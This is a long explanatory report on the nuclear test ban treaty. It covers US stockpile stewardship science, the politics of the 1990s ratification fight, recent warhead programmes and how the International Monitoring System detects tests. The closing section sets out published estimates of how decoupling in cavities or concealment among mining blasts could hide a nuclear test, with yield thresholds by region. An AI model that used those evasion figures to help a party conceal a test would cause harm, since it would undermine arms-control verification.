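ZEUS will fire a short burst of neutrons into the plutonium as the explosive compresses it. The neutrons will start short chains of fissions, and a detector will pick up the gamma rays they give off. The closer *k* comes to 1, the more slowly the gamma rays fade. If each generation of fissions lasts ten billionths of a second, the signal would halve in roughly 66 billionths of a second at *k* = 0.90 and 135 billionths at *k* = 0.95. Scientists can compare the result with their simulations' predictions for both new and old plutonium in the same arrangement. If the signal from the old metal fades faster than expected, ageing has made the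 implosion less effective.

Scorpius is a particle accelerator more than 120 metres long that will use four pulses of electrons to make X-ray images powerful enough to penetrate the compressed metal. Scorpius alone will cost about $2.4 billion, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the detailed budget request sent to Congress in 2026. ZEUS is further along. An official at the Nevada site told the Exchange Monitor, a trade news service, that the machine already existed and only had to be moved underground, which he expected to happen in 2027 or 2028. The move was delayed because Congress gave the project that prepares the tunnel for ZEUS no construction money for the 2026 financial year.

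Even with all three instruments, a subcritical experiment has to stop before the most violent part of a nuclear explosion. The plutonium never gets hot enough for the deuterium and tritium to fuse, so the experiment cannot show whether boosting would work. It also cannot provide direct evidence about the secondary.

### Fusion in a laboratory

Scientists use fusion machines to study matter at those temperatures. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. X-rays from the cylinder's walls then crush a peppercorn-sized capsule containing deuterium and tritium. The Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico uses an enormous pulse of electric current instead of lasers. Scientists also use it to squeeze metal samples and expose components to intense radiation.

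In April 2025, Livermore got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from a NIF shot that used about 2.1 megajoules of laser light. That equals the energy from about 2 kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the 1.8 kilograms the United States once wanted the test ban to allow. The shot was still lawful under the American interpretation that the ban does not cover laser fusion. The Department of Energy is now paying to raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules, which it expects to multiply the fusion yield by five to ten.

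Scientists use NIF to check their understanding of how hot, dense matter absorbs radiation and how fusion spreads through fuel. But the capsule is a simple sphere holding less than a milligram of fuel, and a laser provides the energy. A warhead's secondary is vastly larger, with a different shape and source of radiation. A NIF shot can reveal errors in a simulation's physics, but even a successful shot is not enough to show that a particular warhead would work. Scientists have to rely on the simulation to extrapolate from the capsule to the warhead.

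### The codes and the old tests

The weapons laboratories maintain large computer programs, called codes, to calculate what happens in a warhead from the moment the explosive detonates. The codes divide the warhead into many small cells and calculate how pressure, temperature, radiation and neutrons change in each cell over very short time steps. Simulating a whole weapon in three dimensions takes a lot of computing. The newest machine for the purpose, El Capitan, went into service at Livermore in 2025 and can do about 1.8 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁸) calculations a second. Its equipment cost about $620 million. Los Alamos is getting another supercomputer, Mission.

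A faster computer can solve the equations more accurately, but the equations themselves may still be wrong. Programmers distinguish verification, which checks that the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the answers match reality. The laboratories can validate the codes for most of the physics with the experiments described above, but for a complete nuclear explosion they have only the records of past tests.

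Over 47 years, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests of the kind the treaty now forbids, 928 of them in Nevada. Los Alamos National Laboratory still uses the results to check its simulation codes. Scientists simulate a device exploded decades ago, then compare the calculated yield and other quantities with what instruments recorded at the time. The Department of Energy calls subcritical experiments "the most direct linkage" between today's focused experiments and the nuclear performance measured in the old tests.

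Failed and unusual tests are especially useful because comparing a code only with warheads that worked well would not show whether it could detect one that was about to fail. The department is therefore extending its comparisons to such tests, and to designs that never entered the stockpile. It is also scanning old paper, film and microfiche, partly with AI tools, before the records deteriorate or the people who understand them are gone.

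The test records have limits. Scientists designed most tests to answer the questions of their time, such as whether a new weapon would reach its intended yield, and rarely to learn how forty-year-old plutonium behaves. Instruments also missed things that researchers would now like to know. Codes have traditionally contained numbers that scientists adjusted until the results matched the tests, and these adjustments can hide mistakes in the physics. The code then works for warheads similar to those tested but fails, without warning, for a warhead that differs in an important way. Much of the experimental work since 1992 has aimed to replace adjusted numbers with measured properties.

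### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether a simulation's best estimate of a warhead's performance is good enough. The margin, *M*, is the difference between what scientists expect one part of the warhead to deliver and the minimum that the next part needs. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far wrong that difference might be. A ratio *M*/*U* well above 1 means the warhead should work even if the estimates are off by as much as the scientists think possible.

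In an invented example, a warhead's secondary needs at least 50 units of energy from the primary. The codes predict that the primary will deliver 80, so the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. If ageing then reduces the primary's output to 62 units, the warhead should still work, but the margin falls to 12 and the ratio to 1.2. If the primary lost another 2 units, the ratio would be 1, and the possible error would be as large as the margin.

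The laboratories could respond by increasing the margin, for instance by replacing the tritium more often so that the primary gets a stronger boost. Or they could do experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Cutting it from 10 to 4 would return the ratio to 3 without any change to the warhead. But experiments can also increase the uncertainty, if they reveal that the scientists had been too confident.

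Whether a warhead passes can depend on how the laboratories calculate *U*. In the example, suppose that the primary's output is uncertain by 8 units and the secondary's requirement by 6. If the two errors are independent, the laboratories would usually combine them as the square root of 8² + 6², which is 10. If both could be at their worst together, the total is 14. The aged warhead, which passed with a ratio of 12/10, then has a ratio of 12/14, or about 0.86, and fails. Neither calculation includes effects that nobody has thought of. The ratio helps the laboratories organise what they know and decide which experiment to do next, but it isn't the probability that a warhead will work.

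JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a summary of a study that Congress ordered, likewise defines the end of a pit's life as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. This age differs between weapons, because a warhead with a larger margin can tolerate more change in its plutonium. JASON also warned that some statistical analyses of historical data are "difficult, and risky", especially when the original tests were not designed to isolate the effect in question, and asked for outside reviewers to check these analyses rigorously.

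### The yearly judgement

Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess their warheads and report whether they remain safe and reliable. By law they must also report whether resolving any problem requires an underground nuclear test. The head of US Strategic Command, who would use the weapons, gives a separate opinion, and the reports go to the president and Congress. Other teams check the conclusions of the group that looks after each warhead, so Livermore scientists examine Los Alamos designs and vice versa.

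The arrangement makes named people responsible for saying when the evidence is no longer sufficient. It also keeps testing available as an option. The U.S. Code's *CHAPTER 602*, which governs the programme, requires NNSA's regular stockpile plan to cover readiness for nuclear testing as well as stewardship. No director has so far reported that a test is necessary.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the assessments are classified. The directors also have reasons not to ask for a test, since stewardship funds their laboratories' best machines and a request would start a political crisis. But a director who certified a faulty warhead would be taking a serious risk with national security, and the laboratories were unlikely supporters of a ban, having resisted earlier proposals for one.

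### Has it worked?

The most direct test of whether stewardship works would be to explode an old warhead from the stockpile. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. The best evidence concerns plutonium, because independent scientists have examined the subject three times over twenty years.

In 2006, JASON concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium ageing was concerned. Earlier official estimates had been much shorter, and the finding weakened the case for a large new pit factory. In a short letter in 2019, the group saw no "impending issues for the stockpile" but urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible as a precaution, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*, a commentary in Scientific American,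 criticized the letter for containing "zero new information" on pit lifetimes. JASON explained that the study Congress had asked for was too large to finish in one summer.

The 2026 study is more informative. Until 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile had found no deterioration that would affect a weapon's performance. Scientists then began to see some effects in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and in 2021 NNSA started a ten-year plan to study them. Halfway through, JASON judged that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expects updated estimates of margin and uncertainty for each weapon by 2030.

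This is encouraging in a way that a clean result would not have been, because the programme detected a small change that earlier work had missed, without a nuclear test and long before the change threatened any weapon. But the conclusion covers present performance, and JASON made no public estimate of how many more decades the pits will last. JASON also relied on information from the laboratories whose work it was reviewing. Liang reports that NNSA published a two-page summary in August 2026 and withheld the rest. Other scientists therefore cannot check the reasoning.

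The US National Academies gave a broader endorsement in 2012. Their committee on the technical issues of the test ban found that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without nuclear explosions, and that its ability to do so had improved more than the Academies' 2002 study had expected. The first finding held only if the government kept paying for the scientists and facilities. But the GAO noted in July 2026 that many of the facilities are decades old, and ZEUS has lost most of a year for lack of money.

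Officials of both parties have continued to express confidence in the warheads without testing. Marvin Adams, then in charge of defence programmes at NNSA, said in May 2024 that there was no technical need to resume underground tests, and the agency's head said the same that year. The technical assessment did not change after President Trump later announced new tests. Deb Fischer, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces, said that she had "faith" in the laboratories' models, though she thought it "always good to be ready" to test, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) pointed out that the administration's budget request of April 2026 had no line for nuclear testing. These statements are weaker evidence than the JASON studies, since most officials are repeating what the laboratories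 told them. Even so, an administration that appears to want tests has not claimed that the warheads need them.

### The case that small changes add up

Sceptics usually argue that the warheads are slowly becoming different from the ones the United States tested, rather than that today's warheads are duds. When parts wear out, the laboratories often replace them with something slightly different, because a supplier has closed, a chemical has become illegal or nobody remembers exactly how the original was made. Each replacement may be harmless. In the invented warhead above, a change that removed 3 units of margin would reduce the ratio only from 3 to 2.7, and any reasonable reviewer would approve it. Six such changes would reduce the margin to 12. The uncertainty would probably grow as well, since the codes would be describing a device less and less like the tested one.

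Maintaining the warheads involves changing them. The Department of Energy reports that some components depend on processes it has abandoned for safety reasons or not used for over 30 years, and it plans to replace them with new materials and methods. It is also looking for a new binder for one of its main explosives because of supply problems with the chemicals in the old one. Seven warhead modernisation programmes are under way. The head of NNSA, Williams (2026), told Congress that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons, which means more new parts.

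Sceptics also argue from history. In 1987 three Livermore scientists, George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso, told Congress that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, some of which had surprised the designers. Since experienced people with a working test site were wrong so often, the sceptics doubt that their successors, most of whom have never seen a test, will be right when they rely on a computer. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world rather than only with computer models.

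Ray Kidder, a colleague of the three, examined the same cases for Congress and came to a different conclusion. He found that most of the troublesome weapons had entered service without enough testing, many of them around the time of the 1958–61 testing moratorium. The remaining designs had been tested much more thoroughly, and he thought the country could rebuild them with confidence if it stayed close to the original specifications. This is a good argument for warheads that technicians have only repaired, but it gets weaker as the specifications change. The government has only partly followed Kidder's advice to avoid unnecessary changes.

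The laboratories agree with the sceptics that distance from the tested design matters. In an article on its Nevada work, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) stressed that "minimizing extrapolation is critical" and that experiments should come as close as possible to real conditions. But the laboratories reply that they can now measure many effects that designers in the 1980s had to guess, so they rely less on guesswork when they change a material. They can test the changed part by itself, implode it in a mock primary and, if it affects the plutonium, try it in a subcritical experiment. They can also choose changes that increase the margin against failure, so a refurbished warhead might be less likely to fail even though it differs more from the tested design.

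A few nuclear tests would not establish a warhead's reliability either. If ten warheads of one type exploded correctly in a row, the true reliability could still be as low as 79%, at the usual 90% level of confidence (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1). Even in the testing era, the United States exploded far too few weapons of each type to establish their reliability by counting successes. It relied, as it does now, on understanding why they worked. Unlike a simulation, though, a test could reveal a failure that nobody had thought to include in the code.

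That possibility is remote for an old warhead with its original pit, and JASON's findings make it even more remote. It is harder to dismiss for warheads with newly made pits, because no pit from the new production lines will ever have been through a nuclear test. ZEUS and Scorpius would be the best instruments for comparing new pits with old ones, and JASON wants experiments with them to start before 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest. Pit production may move faster. According to Liang, Trump administration officials have said that Los Alamos could make 100 pits by 2028, which is before the tunnel for Scorpius will be finished.

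## Why the nuclear states accepted the bargain, and what they gained

In the spring of 1993 the American weapons laboratories asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to approve 15 more nuclear tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. Congress had suspended testing the previous autumn, but the law allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems before a complete halt in September 1996. O'Leary surprised her staff by refusing to sign until she understood the issues, so officials arranged a meeting.

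Frank von Hippel, a physicist who opposed further tests, was one of the outsiders at the meeting, and his *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) describes the discussion. The main safety improvement proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which would make an accident less likely to scatter plutonium. The Navy had already turned it down because it could make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range. The laboratories also did not seem to have particular worries about reliability. Once it was clear that O'Leary was unconvinced, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, said in effect that if she paid the laboratories as much for not testing as for testing, "we could see it your way".

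Von Hippel recalled this remark 26 years later, but the budget that followed is consistent with it. According to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), co-written by the official who led the planning, the planners expected stewardship to cost $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing programme had cost. Each laboratory got a large new project: the NIF laser for Livermore, the DARHT X-ray machines for Los Alamos and a microelectronics complex for Sandia. According to von Hippel, NIF saved Livermore, which some officials had thought redundant after the Cold War.

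Critics called the programme a "political payoff". *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, a 1999 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the government could save $2.6 billion of a proposed $4.5 billion a year by inspecting old warheads, rebuilding them to their original designs and cutting the arsenal. The programme has proved more useful than this suggests, since its plutonium research is a large part of why there is confidence in old warheads today. But the critics were right that politics helped set its size. Even Reis and colleagues say that, besides solving problems with warheads, the programme was meant to show other countries that American weapons scientists were still competent.

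### The six safeguards

The military had a different condition: in 1995 the Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tons. The White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995) explains why. The new stewardship facilities would take about ten years to complete. If an indispensable type of warhead developed a fundamental fault in the meantime, engineers might have to rebuild the whole design, and the Pentagon would want to test the result at least as far as boosting, which needed about 500 tons.

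Robert Bell, the official giving the briefing, said that the chances of negotiating such a limit were "very remote". President Clinton therefore promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test in this situation. This left the Pentagon a way to test a faulty warhead without other countries having to accept a treaty that permitted 500-ton explosions. Bell said that every national security agency supported the decision.

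The promise to withdraw became the last of the six safeguards that the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) lists as conditions for American membership.

| Safeguard | What Clinton promised | Main worry it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| A | A stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments | Warheads might deteriorate unnoticed |
| B | Modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists | The laboratories might decline without tests to work on |
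| C | The ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States | The treaty might collapse |
| D | Research on better ways to monitor the ban | Other countries might cheat |
| E | Better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | Other countries might cheat or make unexpected advances |
| F | Readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a vital type of warhead | Stewardship might fail |

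The safeguards won over the leaders of the weapons laboratories and the defence department. The three laboratory directors told the Senate in October 1999 that they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted all six safeguards, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the same basis. President Kennedy had struck a similar deal over the partial test ban of 1963. According to a biography of his defence secretary, cited in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fails to Ban Nuclear Tests*, the military chiefs demanded more money for the laboratories and preparations for a quick return to testing before they would endorse that treaty.

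### Why the Senate still refused

On 13 October 1999, 44 Democrats and four Republicans voted for the treaty, which left it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The resolution included all six safeguards, so the senators who voted against it rejected the treaty even with those safeguards attached.

Many of them doubted that stewardship would work, which was reasonable at the time because the administration was asking for a permanent commitment several years before the main facilities were due to be ready. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, Livermore's director, Tarter (1999), gave the programme an "excellent chance" of success but called it "not a sure thing". He added that Congress had provided less money than requested every year and that important machines were behind schedule. Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, who had all held senior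 security posts, wrote to the Senate that nobody had yet made the scientific case for doing without tests in the long term. Ellis (1999) reported in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* that Senator John Warner compared stewardship to replacing a car's parts without ever turning on the ignition.

The promise of withdrawal was supposed to deal with this risk, and the director of Los Alamos called it "the necessary hedge". But a future president would have to carry it out, probably despite protests from most of the world. A senator who doubted that any president would do so had little reason to value the promise.

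Opponents also thought the ban would bind the United States more tightly than its rivals. Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, who supported the treaty on conditions, told the same hearing that countries still seemed to disagree about which activities it allowed. Instead of "an unverifiable zero", he would have preferred a limit based on what monitors could detect. Clinton had admitted in 1995 that existing systems could not reliably detect very small tests. The safeguards included a promise of research on the problem, but that did not help senators judge the treaty in 1999.

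Party politics made the treaty's defeat more likely. Von Hippel writes that Senator Jon Kyl quietly collected commitments from fellow Republicans to vote against it. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then offered the Democrats a vote within two weeks, with only 18 hours of debate. They accepted because the alternative was no vote until the next Congress. By the time they realised they would lose, 62 senators wanted a postponement, but a few conservatives blocked it. A slower process might have narrowed the margin, though some of the opposition had little to do with tactics. The record of the Senate Armed Services Committee includes letters against the treaty from six former defence secretaries.

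The treaty's opponents did not want to start testing again. The State Department's *Congressional Report* (1999) found a consensus among Senate Republicans for continuing the American moratorium. The laboratories also kept their programme, because its funding did not depend on ratification. Clinton had made most of the concessions for the treaty and got the restraint on testing he wanted, but not the legal commitment.

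### What the laboratories have built since

At first, American officials described the permitted work as maintenance. Bell said the United States was not planning to create new types of weapon, and Tarter described stewardship as a programme for an era of "no new weapon development". This restraint was American policy, but Washington does not read the treaty as forbidding new designs.

Some of the work since then has been ordinary maintenance. Engineers have replaced worn parts to extend the lives of warheads such as the W87, which is carried by land-based missiles. They have also put tested nuclear components into weapons that can do new things. The B61-11, in service by 1999, is an older bomb with a hardened casing that lets it burrow into the ground before exploding. The B61-13, a newer variant of the same bomb, has a high yield and is meant for what Williams calls "certain harder and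 large-area military targets". NNSA finished the first one in May 2025, less than two years after announcing the programme.

Two current programmes go further. One is the W87-1, which will replace the W78, an older land-based missile warhead. The W87-1 is a variant of the tested W87, which already has the less sensitive explosive, but it will contain newly made pits. NNSA expects to build the first in the early 2030s. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA put the programme's cost at $15.9 billion in 2023, a figure that has probably changed since.

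The W93, a submarine missile warhead due to enter production in the mid-2030s, has a new number because it is not a refurbishment of any one existing warhead. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it would be lighter than the two warheads now on American submarines, which would give the missiles a longer range, and that all its nuclear components would be "based on" deployed and previously tested designs. That wording allows changes to the designs. Even if the components were exact copies, combining a primary from one weapon with a secondary from another would produce a pairing that had never been tested in an explosion.

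The United States came closest to a new design with the Reliable Replacement Warhead. In 2005 Congress asked NNSA to study whether stewardship tools could produce a new warhead that would be easier to trust without testing. Los Alamos and Livermore each produced a concept, but Congress did not authorise further development. Uncertainty about untested designs favoured keeping the old ones, and by 2008, von Hippel writes, most of the nuclear weapons establishment had decided that it understood the existing tested designs well enough to keep them indefinitely.

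The permitted work has gone well beyond maintenance, but the United States has not deployed a warhead with a fundamentally untested nuclear design. The 1999 critics expected the laboratories would soon be able to make "entirely new kinds of nuclear weapons", and 27 years later none has entered the stockpile.

The government is now more interested in new weapons. Liang found hints of three novel designs in a $100 million "futures program" in NNSA's 2027 budget request. A Senate defence bill would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Only about a sixth of the $27.4 billion NNSA requested for all its weapons work in 2027 was for research, technology and engineering. Most of the rest would go on modernising and producing warheads and on the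 factories and infrastructure needed to do so.

### India's objection

India anticipated much of this. Its negotiator in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, objected in June 1996 that the "technological preferences" of the nuclear powers were shaping the treaty more than the goal of disarmament was, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). India wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the ban so that it would also cover subcritical experiments and computer-simulated tests, as Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains. It also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, which they refused to discuss. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, complained in the same session that the ban no longer seemed comprehensive.

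In August India blocked the consensus that the Geneva conference needed to adopt the text. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Ledogar, the American negotiator, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its own nuclear option. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly instead, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which suggests that Ledogar was at least partly right about its motives. But India's complaint could still be true whatever its motives, and American laboratories have in fact gone on improving weapons.

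The wider ban India wanted would have been hard to enforce. An inspector could in principle check whether an underground experiment used plutonium, but nobody could check every computer that might simulate a warhead. The ban would also have hampered the stewardship programme that had persuaded the laboratories and the Pentagon to accept zero yield.

Supporters reply that the treaty still blocks the most important improvements. Its preamble says that ending explosions will constrain the "qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The strongest evidence is a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, quoted by the Arms Control Association. The study concluded that without several multi-kiloton tests, even experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested. Monitors would probably detect tests of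 that size.

### Who gains most from the permission

The Academy's finding counters the claim that the ban constrains only newcomers. It also shows that the ban constrains countries unequally, because the range of weapons a country can build with confidence depends on what it tested before the ban. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. According to the Academy's earlier study, a country with little testing experience could develop a simple, bulky fission weapon using only subcritical experiments. The United States, by contrast, can rebuild or adapt compact thermonuclear warheads.

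Better equipment widens the gap. If China and the United States had identical supercomputers and simulation codes, American scientists could still check their results against about 23 times as many explosions, so permission to run simulations is worth more to the United States. A return to testing would narrow the gap. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist interviewed for Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025), thinks that Russia would learn more from new tests than the United States would, and that China would learn far more.

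In the early 1990s the American laboratories argued that the ban would favour Russia. They said American warheads had such high yields for their weight that they would need testing to stay reliable, whereas Russia's heavier designs would be more forgiving. Engineers later increased the American warheads' margins by adding more boost gas, and research improved confidence in the rest of the design. America's lead in data and money was more useful than a rugged warhead, but turning that lead into an advantage took years of spending.

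The other nuclear powers accepted the imbalance partly because they did not stop testing at once. China carried out eight tests between October 1993 and July 1996, the last less than two months before it signed the treaty. France carried out six in 1995 and 1996. Britain had little choice because it tested in Nevada. The United States also offered to share some of its advantage with France. Bell said in 1995 that it had offered computer simulations and would help France use the methods of stewardship, but not develop new types of weapon. He acknowledged that a French spokesman had denied receiving the offer of simulations.

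An exemption for AI safety research would probably favour the leaders in the same way. A company that had trained the most capable models before a ban could keep studying them and its records of how they developed during training. A rival that started later could not legally train equivalents, so the same right to do research would be less useful to it. Sharing models or results would narrow the gap, but it might also give the rival the abilities the ban was meant to restrict.

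## How compliance is checked, and what could escape detection

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth and often leaks radioactive gas into the air. The treaty's International Monitoring System has instruments to detect both, and others to detect explosions in the sea and the atmosphere. When complete, it will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The treaty's organisation in Vienna had certified three stations by October 2000, 264 by February 2011, and more than 300 since. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the US National Academies study that endorsed stockpile stewardship, gives the fullest public account of what the stations can detect.

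| Network | Planned stations | What it records | Smallest explosion it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in rock | 90–560 tons underground, depending on the region |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Under 1 ton in most of the open ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | Tens of tons where coverage is good, 1,000 tons almost everywhere |
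| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also sample gas | Radioactive dust and gas | Under 1 ton in the atmosphere, in most places |

A state that tested at sea or in the open air would almost certainly get caught, so a cheat would go underground.

### From a tremor to a suspected test

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, which produces strong P-waves. These waves squeeze and stretch the rock as they travel, and they reach a seismic station first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more S-waves and more waves along the Earth's surface. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves.

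Analysts first work out which seismic signals at different stations came from the same event. With three stations, they can estimate the event's location, time and depth. An event more than 10 km down is unlikely to be an explosion. For shallower events, analysts compare the strength of the waves that passed through the Earth with the strength of the surface waves, which are relatively weak after an explosion. Surface waves from a small event can disappear in the background noise, so for these events analysts compare high-frequency P- and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 km. In some regions, this method can identify explosions of only a few tons.

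The organisation had to correct its routine screening of seismic events in 2010, after North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests came close to passing as earthquakes. The world has about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4 and ten times as many above magnitude 3, so detecting smaller events means having more harmless tremors to explain.

For small explosions in hard, stable rock, the National Research Council converts magnitude *m* into yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula

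*m* = 4.45 + log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 3.4 therefore corresponds to about 90 tons. The table gives yields for explosions in close contact with such rock.

| Region | Yield with a 90% chance of detection | Yield with a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Least-covered parts of the world | 220 tons | 90 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 90 tons | 35 tons |
| Areas with good regional networks | 20 tons | 6 tons |
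| Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya | 5–15 tons | 2–5 tons |

In places where the rock weakens seismic waves, such as Iran and much of Turkey, the yields in the first two rows would be about 2.5 times as high. The figures date from 2007–10, when the seismic network was incomplete. The National Research Council expected the remaining primary stations to lower the thresholds in Asia by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units, which would reduce the smallest detectable yield by a fifth to just over a third.

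*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) quotes Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, as saying that it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test from about 500 tons of TNT equivalent upwards. Detecting a tremor is easier than establishing its cause. In June 2020, on the day the United States says China held a secret test, the organisation's monitoring network recorded two tiny events, but the organisation could not establish what caused them.

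The organisation sends its data to all member states and leaves each government to judge whether somebody has broken the treaty, even when the signal is clear. The United States has a more sensitive system of its own, with satellites and sampling aircraft, but it keeps much of the data secret, so governments need the shared network's data to argue their case openly.

### What radioactive gas adds

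Seismic waves can show whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, but not whether an explosion was nuclear. The best evidence of a nuclear explosion is usually xenon, a gas that fission produces in several radioactive forms. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock while most other fission products stay trapped. Changes in air pressure can draw more of it to the surface over weeks or months.

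Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, but in a different mix of isotopes than a bomb produces. The mix changes as the isotopes decay, which helps analysts estimate when the explosion happened. They use weather models to trace the air back to its source, and check whether the place and time match a seismic event.

Xenon from an underground test does not always reach a monitoring station. The National Research Council estimated that it might be detectable beyond the test site after at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more. If a 1-kiloton test released a tenth of its xenon at once, the planned gas-monitoring stations would have an average 88% chance of detecting it within 14 days. If the rock held the gas in, outsiders would detect a suspicious tremor but have no proof that the explosion was nuclear.

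### Muffling an explosion

A government that wanted to hide a larger test could try decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits close to the rock, so much of the shock passes into the rock. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crack or permanently deform them, and most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The decoupling factor is the real yield divided by the yield estimated from distant seismometers.

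The United States showed in its 1966 Sterling test that a cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion. It exploded a 380-ton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion. To distant stations the test looked like one of 5.4 tons, a decoupling factor of 70. A larger Soviet test in salt at Azgir in 1976 achieved a factor of only 10 to 20. Theoretical calculations have predicted 1.8 to 4 times as much muffling as experiments have produced. Nobody is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, but chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons suggest a factor of 20 to 40.

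In theory, these factors allow serious cheating. In Asia, a state that accepted a 10% risk of detection by distant stations could test 2.5 kilotons in salt, or 0.7 to 1.4 kilotons in hard rock. If stations closer to the site also provided data, the limits would fall to 400 tons in salt and 100–200 tons in hard rock.

Hiding a nuclear test by muffling it in an underground cavity, known as decoupling, would be difficult in practice, according to the National Research Council. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, and larger, deeper cavities are more likely to collapse. Both well-documented decoupled tests used cavities left by earlier nuclear explosions, whose locations are known. A state could dissolve a new cavity in a salt dome, but intelligence agencies would probably notice the work. Few places have suitable domes, and most of the former Soviet ones are now in Kazakhstan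 rather than Russia. Muffling is also less effective at the high frequencies that nearby stations record, and it makes gas more likely to leak, because the explosion does not heat and deform the surrounding rock as an ordinary one does.

A state that cheated would not know the decoupling factor in advance. If its engineers planned for a factor of 40 and got 20, the signal would be twice as strong as expected. A cautious state would therefore test well below the theoretical limit, especially if it needed a series of tests. With a 90% chance of hiding each test, it would have only a 35% chance of hiding all ten in a series of ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The National Research Council concluded that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below a kiloton even with full decoupling. At Novaya Zemlya the limit would be 200 tons at most.

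Hiding a test among mining blasts is even less promising. Mines set off their explosives in a rapid sequence, so a single large explosion would look unusual, and the nuclear explosion would have to be less than a tenth the size of the blasts covering it. The method is impractical for tests above 10 to 50 tons.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at its Nevada site to learn how to detect decoupled tests, which are set off in a cavity to muffle them. NNSA (2026) reports that researchers added radioactive tracers and took measurements with accelerometers, seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, gas and tracer samplers, and weather instruments. Measuring one explosion in several ways should help them find signals that a cavity does not muffle. They will use the data to check their models and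 improve the software that searches for nuclear explosions. NNSA's announcement did not give the size of the charge or any results.

The National Research Council had recommended research of this kind in 2012 because there was so little evidence on decoupling. Chemical explosions are an imperfect substitute for nuclear ones, which release their energy from a much smaller volume. These experiments can also create suspicion, because an explosion in a tunnel at a nuclear test site looks worrying from outside even if its purpose is to help enforce the ban. According to Rusten, Russia and others questioned similar explosions that the United States carried out in October 2023 and May 2024.

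### Tests too small to detect

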